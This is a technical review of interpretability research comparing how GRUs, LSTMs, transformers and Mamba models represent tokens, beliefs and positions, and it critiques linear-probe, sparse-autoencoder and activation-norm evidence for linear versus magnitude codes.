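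A small example shows how rotation lets a network store more numbers than it has dimensions. Suppose each step turns the state by 90 degrees and halves it. Numbers that arrived 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps ago have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 0) and (0, −0.125). To output the number from 3 steps ago, the network can multiply the state's second entry by −8 and apply ReLU. The numbers from 0 and 2 steps ago don't affect the result. A positive number from 1 step ago makes the result negative, and ReLU sets it to zero.

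The example works only if the inputs are positive and rarely occur close together. Otherwise, the number from 1 step ago can cancel the one the network should output. Much older inputs also interfere slightly, since a number from 7 steps ago still contributes a sixteenth of its value. Shi and colleagues, reviewing a 2026 paper by Sharma and others on the same task, describe the general rule for networks with a ReLU output. Under their approximation, an input of the wrong age causes no such interference if its vector has a zero or negative inner product with the output vector.

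In these spirals, direction carries much of the information about when an input arrived, even though the network is very narrow. This fits the idea that a shortage of dimensions doesn't by itself lead to a pure magnitude code. However, it doesn't test the GRU result, because the delay task uses numbers instead of tokens as inputs, requires the network to output only one age at a time, and never feeds the network's answers back to it as input.

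## Experiments that hold the task fixed and change the architecture

Csordás and colleagues trained only GRUs, so their results don't show whether a transformer, or a recurrent network without gates, would have stored the same tokens differently. Four later studies varied the architecture, but none used the repeat task. Three of them trained transformers and recurrent networks on the same data to predict the next token of a random process, then compared how each network's activations stored what it had inferred so far. The fourth kept the transformer and replaced its output layer.

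### Belief states in four architectures

Suppose a machine tosses one of two hidden coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%, and after each toss the machine swaps coins with a probability of 10%. The past matters for predicting the next toss only through the probability that coin A is now in use. This probability is the belief state. If it starts at 0.5, it changes like this:

| Tosses so far | Belief in coin A | Chance of heads next |
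|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| heads, heads | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| heads, tails | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| tails, heads | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Updating a belief is nonlinear because Bayes' rule involves a division, but a network could still store the result linearly. With three hidden states, a belief is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points that different histories lead to can form a fractal.

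In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) looked for an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from a network's activations to the correct belief states. They trained a transformer, an LSTM, a GRU and a vanilla RNN, which has no gates, on each of four random processes. Each of the 16 networks had four layers of 64 units and read sequences of eight tokens. The three recurrent types had the same settings and differed only in their gates.

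One process had three hidden states. No finite set of hidden states can generate the other three, but three or four numbers, updated after each token, still summarise everything in the past that matters. (Riechers and colleagues call these processes "quantum" or "post-quantum" because the update rules resemble those of physical theories. The networks are ordinary ones.)

The affine map recovered the belief geometry from all 16 networks, and it fitted untrained networks much worse. For the transformers and LSTMs, the cosine similarities between recovered beliefs matched those between true beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.99 to 1.00. That match follows from the good fit, so it isn't separate evidence. For the GRUs and vanilla RNNs, the evidence consists of plots of the recovered geometry and bar charts of the errors, which show the same pattern.

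The test is fairly easy to pass. The map uses 256 numbers from all four layers at once, so it can recover a belief even if no single layer fully represents it. The map could also overfit, because it has 257 coefficients for each number it predicts, and one of the processes has only two tokens and therefore at most 510 sequences of up to eight tokens. Riechers and colleagues used cross-validation to limit overfitting, and the map had just as many coefficients when fitted to the untrained networks, so overfitting probably doesn't explain the result. But they trained each combination of architecture and process with only one random seed.

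The process with two tokens is also the most informative, because its next-token distribution depends on a single number while its belief state varies in three dimensions. The output layer therefore can't be directly responsible for the linear form of the whole belief. In the process with three hidden states, by contrast, the next-token probabilities determine the belief completely, so a network that predicts well must have the belief available just before the output.

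### Five processes behind one token

Adding more hidden processes makes it possible to ask about linear representation as well as linear accessibility. Take two coin machines that run independently, with beliefs p and q. A factored representation stores the beliefs separately, as (p, q). A joint representation stores the probability of every combination of coins:

(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q))

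These four numbers add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A linear probe can read p from either representation, since the first two entries of the joint one add up to p. But raising p by 0.1 always adds (0.1, 0) to the factored representation, whereas it adds

0.1 · (q, 1 − q, −q, −(1 − q))

to the joint one, and this vector depends on q. Between q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the abstraction score for p is only 0.22. So the factored representation is linear in the full sense, and the joint one is linearly accessible only.

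Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes. At each step, three emit one of three symbols and two emit one of four. Each token stands for a combination of all five symbols, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens, and a token's number doesn't indicate which symbols it combines. The belief about each process varies in two dimensions, so the factored representation takes up 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while the joint one takes up 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

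In a four-layer transformer of width 120, accounting for 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 afterwards. The joint representation would have needed about 135, which is more than a network of width 120 has, so the more important result is that transformers of width 480 also learned a factored representation. Linear regression recovered all five beliefs.

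To check whether the five beliefs had separate subspaces, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process at a time and kept the others fixed. The subspaces for the five processes had 14 dimensions in total, while all the data together took up 12, so the subspaces were close to perpendicular. In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain, and each depended on the symbols of those before it. A factored representation still loses no information in this case, and the transformer again used about 10 dimensions.

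The output layer may explain much of this. Because the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of five symbol probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The three processes with three symbols have two independent log-ratios each, and the two with four symbols have three each, so 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 dimensions are enough to produce every token's score. Shai and colleagues took their main measurements after the last block, where the unembedding is applied to the residual stream. The affine fit is also to be expected, because each symbol's probability in the three-symbol processes always lies between 0.26 and 0.48, and a logarithm is almost a straight line over that range. But the token embeddings also had about 12 substantial dimensions, so the factoring begins well before the output.

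### Vanilla RNNs and LSTMs on the same five processes

Shai and colleagues also trained two-layer recurrent networks on the five independent processes. A vanilla RNN of width 32 matched the transformer, with about 95% of its activation variance in 10 dimensions. At width 64, the vanilla RNN used about 16 dimensions. An LSTM used more than 10 even at width 32, much like the width-64 vanilla RNN. They could linearly recover all five beliefs from every network they tested.

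Networks of width 32 or 64 are too narrow to hold the joint representation, so they couldn't have learned it. A vanilla RNN of width 256 is a fairer test because it is wide enough to hold it. The distribution of its variance was much closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

The extra dimensions could have causes other than a network mixing beliefs about different processes. A recurrent state passes through a tanh, which can bend a flat sheet of beliefs into more dimensions, and the state may also contain traces of old tokens. The LSTM's wider spread at width 32 hints that gates make a representation less purely linear, but this is only one comparison, and width has a similar effect in the vanilla RNN, which has no gates. The transformers' widths ran from 48 to 480, so none was as narrow as the smallest recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues leave open what causes the differences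 between the architectures.

### Factoring when it costs accuracy

Factoring loses information if the beliefs become correlated. Shai and colleagues produced such correlations by giving each token a probability ε of being replaced by a random one.

To see why this matters, go back to the two coin machines. Suppose a token indicates that both are using coin A, and that there is an even chance that the token is genuine. If it is noise, each machine uses coin A with a probability of 0.5. The probability that both use coin A is then

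0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

Each machine separately has a probability of 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.75 is only 0.5625. The two beliefs therefore no longer determine the joint probability, so a network that stores only them predicts less well than it could.

The transformers nevertheless went through a factored stage at every noise level from 0 to 0.5. Their activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, then expanded later as the loss continued to fall. At noise levels up to ε = 0.05, the final representation was nearly the same as without noise. At high noise levels, it used many more dimensions, but its distribution of variance remained closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

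Shai and colleagues see this as an inductive bias of the architecture, a preference for some solutions over others that would fit the data equally well or better. Training dynamics could also explain it. In the linear networks discussed earlier, strong patterns in the data grow exponentially faster than weak ones. Correlations between the processes are probably a weaker pattern than the processes themselves, so gradient descent could learn the correlations later in almost any network. Training recurrent networks on the noisy processes would help separate the two explanations, but the results with noise cover only transformers.

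### Sixty recurrent networks and a walker on a grid

In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), the network has to track a position rather than a probabilistic belief about a hidden process. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid, takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, and must finish at a fixed endpoint. The network sees up to eight moves and predicts the next one. Position and time are a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else about the past improves the prediction.

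For instance, a walker two cells to the right of the origin, with 12 steps left to return there, goes left with probability 34%, right with 17%, and up or down with 24% each. One variant of the task has two possible endpoints. Another has obstacles placed so that three positions have the same probabilities for the next move but different futures after it.

The transformers' first attention layer gives nearly equal weight to all moves so far and averages a fixed vector for each. For example, the four moves right, right, up, left take the walker to (1, 1), so the average displacement is (0.25, 0.25). A separate part of the same average depends on the time t. In all three variants, the activation after attention is therefore close to a linear function of x/t, y/t and log t, where (x, y) is the walker's position. The MLP then converts these coordinates into the probabilities that each variant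 requires.

The researchers fitted linear maps in both directions. *Decoding* predicts the coordinates from the activation, so it measures how linearly accessible the coordinates are. *Encoding* predicts the activation from the coordinates, so a high score means the activation contains little else. The curve (z, z²) would score perfectly on decoding z but could score low on encoding.

They then trained 60 recurrent networks, covering LSTMs and GRUs with one or two layers, five widths from 16 to 256, and the three variants. Nearly all predicted as well as possible, though the smallest fell slightly short when there were obstacles. Decoding was nearly perfect at moderate widths. A second statistic, the three numbers that determine the next-move probabilities, had a decoding R² of about 0.99 at width 64 even with obstacles.

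Encoding was different:

| What the coordinates had to predict | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Transformer, after attention | 0.86–0.99 |
| LSTM and GRU states | 0.48–0.79 |

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* attributes the gap to other variance in the recurrent states, mixed in with the statistic. Before fitting in this direction, the researchers averaged the activations of all paths that reach the same position at the same time, so this variance can't come from the order of the moves. It must depend on position and time in a way that isn't linear in the three coordinates. In plots, the recurrent states form a dome for the single endpoint and a bowl for two endpoints, which also suggests that they are curved.

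The choice of coordinates may also account for some of the gap. Attention computes averages, so x/t is a natural coordinate for a transformer. A recurrent network that adds up moves would store x, which isn't a linear function of x/t and log t. With a single endpoint and no obstacles, the three numbers that determine the next move explained 91% of the variance in the top recurrent layer. They explained only 43% with two endpoints and 13% with obstacles.

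The result also depends on where in the transformer activations are measured. Across 36 transformers, the fit to the coordinates on held-out positions was 0.84 to 0.99 after attention but 0.08 to 0.86 after the MLP. (The captions are ambiguous about the direction of this fit, but the description of the method implies encoding.) The activation after the MLP is arguably the closer counterpart to a recurrent network's top state, which feeds its output layer directly. By that comparison, the recurrent states were not unusually nonlinear.

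LSTMs and GRUs of all sizes had very similar representations, which means the exact design of the gates made little difference. The study didn't include a vanilla RNN, so it can't show what effect having gates has.

### Replacing the linear output layer

The three prediction studies used a linear output layer followed by a softmax. Saurez and colleagues changed this output stage to support their theorem that any feature a transformer decodes through a linear interface occupies a fixed subspace.

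They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where a divided by b is the number c for which c × b and a leave the same remainder when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1.

Transformers that learn modular arithmetic often develop Fourier representations, which place the numbers around circles so that addition becomes rotation. Rotation also works for division modulo 97, because every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and dividing two powers subtracts their exponents. A circle suits a linear output layer well. If the answer is at angle θ and the output vector for number k points at angle θₖ, the score for k is cos(θ − θₖ), which is highest for the correct number.

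Saurez and colleagues replaced the linear output layer with an MLP. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations without letting it influence the transformer. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while the probe reached about 20%. Guessing would give 1%, so the activations had some linearly readable information about the answer, but much less than the MLP could extract. The embeddings showed no circle. With some other random seeds, the transformer developed Fourier structure, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

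The main account of the experiment mentions several seeds but does not give the number that developed circles. Nine runs in ten would mean that training favours linear structure even when nothing requires it, while one in ten would mean that the usual linear output layer is mostly responsible for that structure.

That account also doesn't describe a matching run with a linear output layer. Such a control would hardly be necessary for the probe's accuracy, because a linear output layer that gets 95% of answers right is itself a linear probe with 95% accuracy. It would be useful for the embeddings and earlier layers, where the result isn't guaranteed in advance. Without it, we don't know how far back into the network the output layer's influence reaches.

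Saurez and colleagues present the result as an alternative to the theory of Jiang and colleagues. The result doesn't really conflict with that theory, because the MLP removes the inner product that the theory assumes. But the experiment shows that without the inner product, cross-entropy loss and gradient descent are not enough to produce linear representations.

### How much each task requires the network to store

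Vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs all learned linearly readable states in the first study, with the same settings apart from their gates. This is the most direct evidence that gating alone doesn't produce nonlinear codes. Their 64 units per layer were also no more than the narrow GRUs had when they learned a magnitude code for the repeat task. The tasks differ a great deal, however, in what a network has to carry forward and how much of it the output layer uses at once:

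| Task | What the network must carry | What the next output depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden process | A belief that varies in two or three dimensions | One or more of those dimensions |
| Five hidden processes | Five beliefs, ten dimensions in total | All ten |
| Grid walker | Position and time | Two or three numbers computed from them |
| Division modulo 97 | One number out of 97 | That number |
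| Repeat task | Up to nine exact tokens | One token |

In the first four tasks, most of the information the network carries affects the next output, so a linear output layer favours a linear code for most of it. In the repeat task, the output layer favours a linear code only for the next token. The process with two tokens and the walker with obstacles are partial exceptions, since they require networks to carry information that doesn't affect the next output. The recurrent networks stored that information in linearly readable form too, but it amounted to only a few numbers.

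The prediction tasks also tolerate small errors better, because a slightly wrong belief makes the next prediction only slightly worse. A belief also compresses the whole history into a few numbers before storage becomes difficult, but the random tokens in the repeat task can't be compressed this way.

The output layer and the pressure to compress are therefore more plausible causes of the GRUs' magnitude code than gates alone. But neither is sufficient, because the GRUs without feedback had both and still learned a mostly linear code at width 64.

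The LSTMs' extra dimensions and the curved states in the grid study would be expected if the additive residual stream contributes to linearity. But these results concern only linear representation, and linear accessibility was high in both architectures. The comparisons also change several things at once. Transformers have attention and layer normalisation as well as an additive stream, and in the study of five processes the transformers also had twice as many layers. A closer test of the GRU result would be to train vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and transformers on the repeat task, with and without feedback, at the same widths.

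## What pretrained transformers and state space models show

Researchers can hold almost everything constant when they train small networks on artificial tasks, but the results may not carry over to models with thousands of dimensions that learn from real text. Pretrained models can help test whether they do, although any two usually differ in several ways. The most useful comparison so far is between transformers and Mamba, a state space model whose gated update resembles a GRU's.

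### How widely the activations spread

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, and two state space models of the same sizes, Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B. They recorded the residual stream in every layer for about 500,000 tokens of educational web text. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a disproportionately large share of the variance. The state space models spread their variance much more evenly and effectively used more dimensions in all but the final layers.

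They then looked at Jamba2, a hybrid with both attention layers and Mamba layers. After each attention layer, the leading direction's share of the variance rose and the effective number of dimensions fell, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. This is better evidence than the comparison between separate models, because all the layers of Jamba2 share one stream, one training set and one objective. (The paper also says that IsoScore, a measure of evenness, rose after attention. By its own definition of the score it should have fallen, so this is presumably a slip.)

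Uneven variance across directions doesn't make a representation less linear, though. Suppose two independent features each have their own dimension and a variance of 1, so each accounts for 50% of the total. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, its share rises to 99%, and RankMe, the measure of effective dimensions that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use, falls from 2 to about 1.4. But if we also divide a linear probe's first weight by 10, it gives exactly the same readings as before.

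Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's probing experiment addresses the question more directly. It uses Wikipedia sentences that state facts, such as a country's capital or a person's occupation, and a linear probe has to identify the object of the fact, such as the name of the capital. The probe compresses the activation to r numbers and classifies it from those. For the same r, they found closely matched accuracy in transformers and Mamba at every depth. Removing the leading directions, or keeping only those, also had similar effects in both. So the dominant direction in transformers doesn't seem to hold more of this information than its counterpart in Mamba.

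The task is easier than it sounds because the probe reads the activation at the last token of the object's name, so it can often succeed just by recognising the current word. Both kinds of model start from an embedding of that word and add to it, so neither is likely to make the word hard to decode.

Mamba and Pythia agreed closely on two other measurements. When the researchers compressed a single token's activation with an autoencoder and put the reconstruction back, the output changed by similar amounts in both models, except in the last Mamba layer, which was much more sensitive. The tokens nearest to a given token were also largely the same in both models at similar depths. This overlap appeared within the first 4% of Pythia's training, long before the overall spread of its activations settled.

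### What the 99.98% match counts

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared individual features instead. They took activations from the middle of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m while both models read the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. A sparse autoencoder for each model broke the activations down into features, 12,288 for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. For each feature, they recorded only whether it was active on each token. They then scored every pair of one Mamba feature and one Pythia feature by

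J = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which at least one is active)

and matched each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that gave the highest J.

Their main result is that 12,285 of the Mamba features (99.98%) were strongly aligned with a Pythia feature, meaning that their best J was above 0.35. The highest J for any feature was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a J of 0.35 means that they share 52% of their tokens, and a J of 0.41 means 58%. Even the best-matched pair therefore differed on many of the tokens they responded to.

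Nagaraj and colleagues based the cut-off on the scores themselves, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. They had no random baseline and leave that to future work. A baseline is essential here, because the overlap between unrelated features depends on how often they are active:

| Share of tokens on which each feature is active | J expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.25 |
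| 52% | 0.35 |

Choosing the best of 32,768 candidates raises the chance level further, because it tends to select Pythia features that are active on almost every token. For example, a Mamba feature active on 38% of tokens and an unrelated Pythia feature active on 90% would have a J of about 0.36, enough to count as aligned.

The narrow range of scores makes this a serious concern. If the features were sparse, some would probably match almost perfectly, such as those for one particular word, and others hardly at all. Instead, nearly every feature scored between 0.35 and 0.41, which looks more like the overlap of features that are active much of the time.

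The matching also goes only from Mamba features to Pythia features. At least 20,480 Pythia features are not the best match for any Mamba feature, and the 99.98% figure doesn't cover them.

Among the few poorly matched features, one Mamba feature responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest Pythia feature responded only to the times. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba has to combine unrelated items because its state has a fixed size. The size of the autoencoder could also explain the difference, since Mamba's had fewer than half as many features as Pythia's, and an autoencoder with fewer features has to combine more items whatever the model does.

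The broader conclusion may still be right. Nagaraj and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which Wang and others compared the same kinds of model using correlations between feature activations and also found broad agreement.

### The part of Mamba that nobody compared

Mamba also has a residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a matrix, runs a recurrence along the sequence, and adds the result back through another matrix. An unembedding matrix then turns the final stream into token scores, as in a transformer. Comparing Mamba with Pythia therefore compares attention with a gated recurrence in an otherwise similar design. It doesn't isolate the effect of the residual stream, because both models have one. If they have similar linear features, the cause could be the stream, the output layer, the training objective or the training text.

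The gates act on Mamba's recurrent state, which neither study examined. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz left it out to compare equivalent parts of the models. A Mamba layer could store several earlier tokens by magnitude in its state and write to the stream, in linear form, only the one it currently needs. The narrow GRUs did something similar, since their output layer could read the next token linearly while the later ones remained in a magnitude code.

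### Circles and spirals

Transformers contain some features that don't fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles described earlier through an automated search. They grouped feature vectors from sparse autoencoders that pointed in similar directions, then ranked the groups by how hard they were to split into simpler parts. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the one for months ranked 28th.

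They then tested whether larger models use such circles by asking questions like which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They located the circle in the activation of the weekday token, moved the activation to the point for another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

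They also moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day. In GPT-2, the radius seems to reflect the intensity of the feature, which makes the shape more like a cone. This is the opposite of an onion representation, where the vector's magnitude encodes position in the sequence.

A circular representation of the days of the week is compatible with linear reads. Going forward two days means rotating the plane by about 103 degrees, which a single matrix can do. If the number of days varies, the network needs a nonlinear step to multiply quantities that depend on the day by quantities that depend on the number, but it can still read both inputs linearly.

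The survey by Lee and colleagues also lists spirals. Kantamneni and Tegmark found them for the numbers in two-digit additions in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and Lei and Cooper found them for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. A simple spiral for a number n is

n·u + cos(2πn/T)·v + sin(2πn/T)·w

where u, v and w are fixed perpendicular vectors and T is the number of steps in one turn. A probe along u recovers n exactly. But going from 3 to 4 adds a different vector than going from 7 to 8, so n by itself isn't linearly represented. As with the curve (z, z²), one can make the representation linear by counting the cosine and sine as features in their own right.

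The extra dimensions let a linear read extract more properties of n. If T is 10, the position around the circle gives the last digit, which no threshold on n could do. A component with a period of 2 would be 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a linear probe could tell whether n is even, which it couldn't do from the plain count in an LSTM. Linear reads can therefore favour spreading a variable over several directions rather than putting it on a single line, because later layers can then read more of its properties in one step.

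| Representation | Is the activation a sum of fixed vectors? | Can a linear probe read it? | Is each variable one-dimensional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday circle | Yes, one vector per day | Yes | No |
| Number spiral | Yes, if cosine and sine count as features | Yes, including properties such as the last digit | No |
| Onion representation in a GRU | Roughly | Not for later positions | Several positions share the same directions |

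Lee and colleagues note that studies reported nonlinear representations most often in the last layer, which is where we would expect linear structure from the theories about next-token prediction. A spiral there is compatible with those theories because the softmax only requires the token scores to be linear in the activation. The activation can still be a nonlinear function of the number it represents. The only magnitude code in the survey's table is the one Csordás and colleagues found in GRUs.

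### Does the length of a transformer's activation carry information?

Some recent studies have tested a cruder kind of magnitude code in transformers, in which the length of the whole activation vector carries information. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, examined seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets about truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They trained separate linear probes on the activations, on the activations scaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. The probes on scaled activations did about as well as the probes on unscaled ones, while the probes on length were close to chance. This was true even for Gemma 2, whose activations vary much more in length than the other models' do.

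Overall length is therefore not how these models store these concepts. But an onion representation depends on the relative sizes of the parts, and the test can't detect it. Take the earlier code with the first token at full size and the second at one tenth:

| Sequence | Activation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| b, b | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 |
| b, c | (1, 0.1) | 1.005 |
| c, b | (0.1, 1) | 1.005 |
| c, c | (0, 1.1) | 1.1 |

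The length gives no information about whether the second token is b or c. The best linear probe for that token gets three of the four sequences right, both before and after scaling the activations to length 1. A magnitude code can therefore produce the pattern that Aparin and Gaintseva found, in which scaling makes no difference and length alone is useless. But with a magnitude code, unlike in their results, the probe on the original activations would also do poorly.

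Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, come closest to reporting a role for magnitude in a transformer. They either rotated activations in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M or changed their length, moving them the same distance δ in both cases. Activations in these layers typically have a length of 15 to 25.

| | No change | Length changed | Direction changed |
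|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss, δ = 1 | – | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| Increase in loss, δ = 5 | – | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| Accuracy on subject-verb agreement, δ = 5 | 89.5% | 69.1% | 87.9% |

Rotation damaged general prediction far more than changes in length did, but changes in length did more damage when the model had to choose between sentences such as "the dogs run" and "the dogs runs".

Changing the vector's length may affect agreement by altering the balance between the contributions of earlier and later layers. Layer normalisation removes the change in length from the next layer's input, but that layer then adds its output to a longer or shorter vector. The effect on agreement therefore does not establish that the model stores grammatical number in the length.

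The design also leaves room for other explanations. Vardhan and Sai Teja chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten an activation. If the two sentences in a pair were treated differently, that alone could have changed which one the model preferred. The distances also stopped being equal after the first altered layer. By layer 15, the rotated activations were 2.8 times as far from their original positions as the rescaled ones, which contributes to the difference in loss. Models with RMS normalisation showed a different pattern.

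Length can affect a model through this balance even when it doesn't encode a concept. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations strongly towards a concept, lengthening them by up to 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 without much change in the steering's intended effect. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) interprets length as a measure of confidence, which would make it closer to Olah's idea of intensity than to a label for position.

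In vision models, *Norm or Direction?* (2026) reports that length matters more in some architectures than in others. It scaled the vector for each image patch to length 1 and used the model's own classifier to identify the image from that single patch. VMamba, which uses a state space model, remained much more accurate than MambaOut, which drops the recurrence and whose accuracy fell to 31.5%. If a classifier only takes inner products, scaling its input multiplies every class score by the same number and leaves the winner unchanged, so the drop must come from constant terms or a nonlinear step in the classifier. The classifier may not be suited to inputs of length 1, so the result doesn't show that MambaOut stores the class in the length.

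### What linear tools can miss

A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct an onion representation perfectly without revealing that magnitude encodes order. In the two-token code above, a feature for b can read the first entry and a feature for c the second, which lets the autoencoder reconstruct all four activations exactly with at most two active features. The feature for b has a value of 1 when b comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, but a researcher who labels features by their strongest examples would call it "b" and might dismiss the small values as noise. The comparison by Nagaraj and colleagues would miss the distinction completely, because it records only whether a feature is active, and both features are active for "b, c" and for "c, b".

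Engels and colleagues found the circles using sparse autoencoders, but only because the autoencoders had covered each circle's plane with many similar directions that could be grouped together. An onion representation uses one direction for several variables, so grouping similar directions can't reveal it. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few multidimensional features that they could interpret. Such features may be rare, they may mostly have more than two dimensions, or the search may miss them.

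Similarly, as the measurements in Gemma 4 illustrate, a successful linear probe doesn't show that a concept has one consistent direction. It also can't show how the model stores anything the researchers didn't probe for. Lee and colleagues list 11 papers with examples of linear representations and 6 with counterexamples, but nearly 40 that assume linearity to justify a method. They point out that researchers who never try a nonlinear method can't rule out that it would work better. The literature therefore contains many linear features partly because researchers have looked for them.

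### Maps that can find anything

Allowing any nonlinear method creates the opposite problem. Sutter and colleagues took the subspace swaps used on the GRUs and replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network, and this method succeeded even on untrained language models. They also varied the network's size and applied it at different stages of Pythia-410M's training.

At around step 3,000, the model started learning to identify which of two named people receives something. An eight-layer map produced nearly perfect swaps throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect swaps only later, and a linear map's performance roughly followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues say this might incline one towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't formally justify the inference. They add that the linear map sometimes scored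 higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

Nonlinear maps also hide differences that linear maps reveal. In a three-layer network that had to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests that the third layer stored the comparisons differently. Nonlinear maps worked almost equally well in all three layers, so they did not reveal this difference.

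Testing on new data can expose some of these false successes. Sutter and colleagues found that a nonlinear map failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, although it worked on new sentences with familiar names. A good test therefore has to vary whatever the map could have memorised.

### Searching for magnitude codes in a large model

None of the experiments on pretrained models above was designed to find an onion representation. A fair search would start under conditions that favor one. In the GRUs, a single vector had to hold several items from the same set, only one item was needed at a time, and each answer was returned as the next input. Language models already receive their own output when they generate text. But a transformer can usually attend to each item in its original position, so researchers would have to block attention to the list and make the model answer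 from one later position. A pretrained model may fail under these conditions. Mamba's recurrent state is a more natural place to look, because almost all of a layer's information about earlier tokens has to be stored there.

Short lists would be best, because interference from the many other features in a large model's state would first corrupt the later tokens in an onion representation.

The hypothesis should also be specific enough to fail. Suppose researchers average over many lists and measure how the state changes when c replaces b in the first position (d₁) and in the second (d₂). If each position has its own subspace and these are perpendicular, d₁ and d₂ will be perpendicular too. A pure magnitude code instead predicts

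d₂ = s·d₁

with the same number s for every pair of words. Researchers could estimate s from some words, then predict d₂ for entirely different words from their d₁ alone. This would be the kind of test that the nonlinear map failed. In the GRUs, the scales differed between channels, so a realistic search might have to allow a separate s for each channel. That version also fits networks with separate subspaces, so researchers would need linear probes and subspace swaps to tell the two apart.

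Parallel changes aren't sufficient evidence either, because a model that records which words have occurred but not their order would produce them too. Researchers could settle this by swapping the sizes of two tokens in the state, such as b at size 1 and c at size 0.4, and letting the model continue. The model should then output c, b instead of b, c if size encodes position, but keep the original order if size encodes intensity. When the two token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the swap doesn't change the length of their weighted sum, which avoids the ambiguity in the experiments by Vardhan and Sai Teja.

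The same procedure should fail on a model with random weights and on a network known to store its items linearly. A standard MLP probe would not be an adequate substitute, since it recovered only 4% of the sequences from the narrow GRUs that stored nearly all of them.
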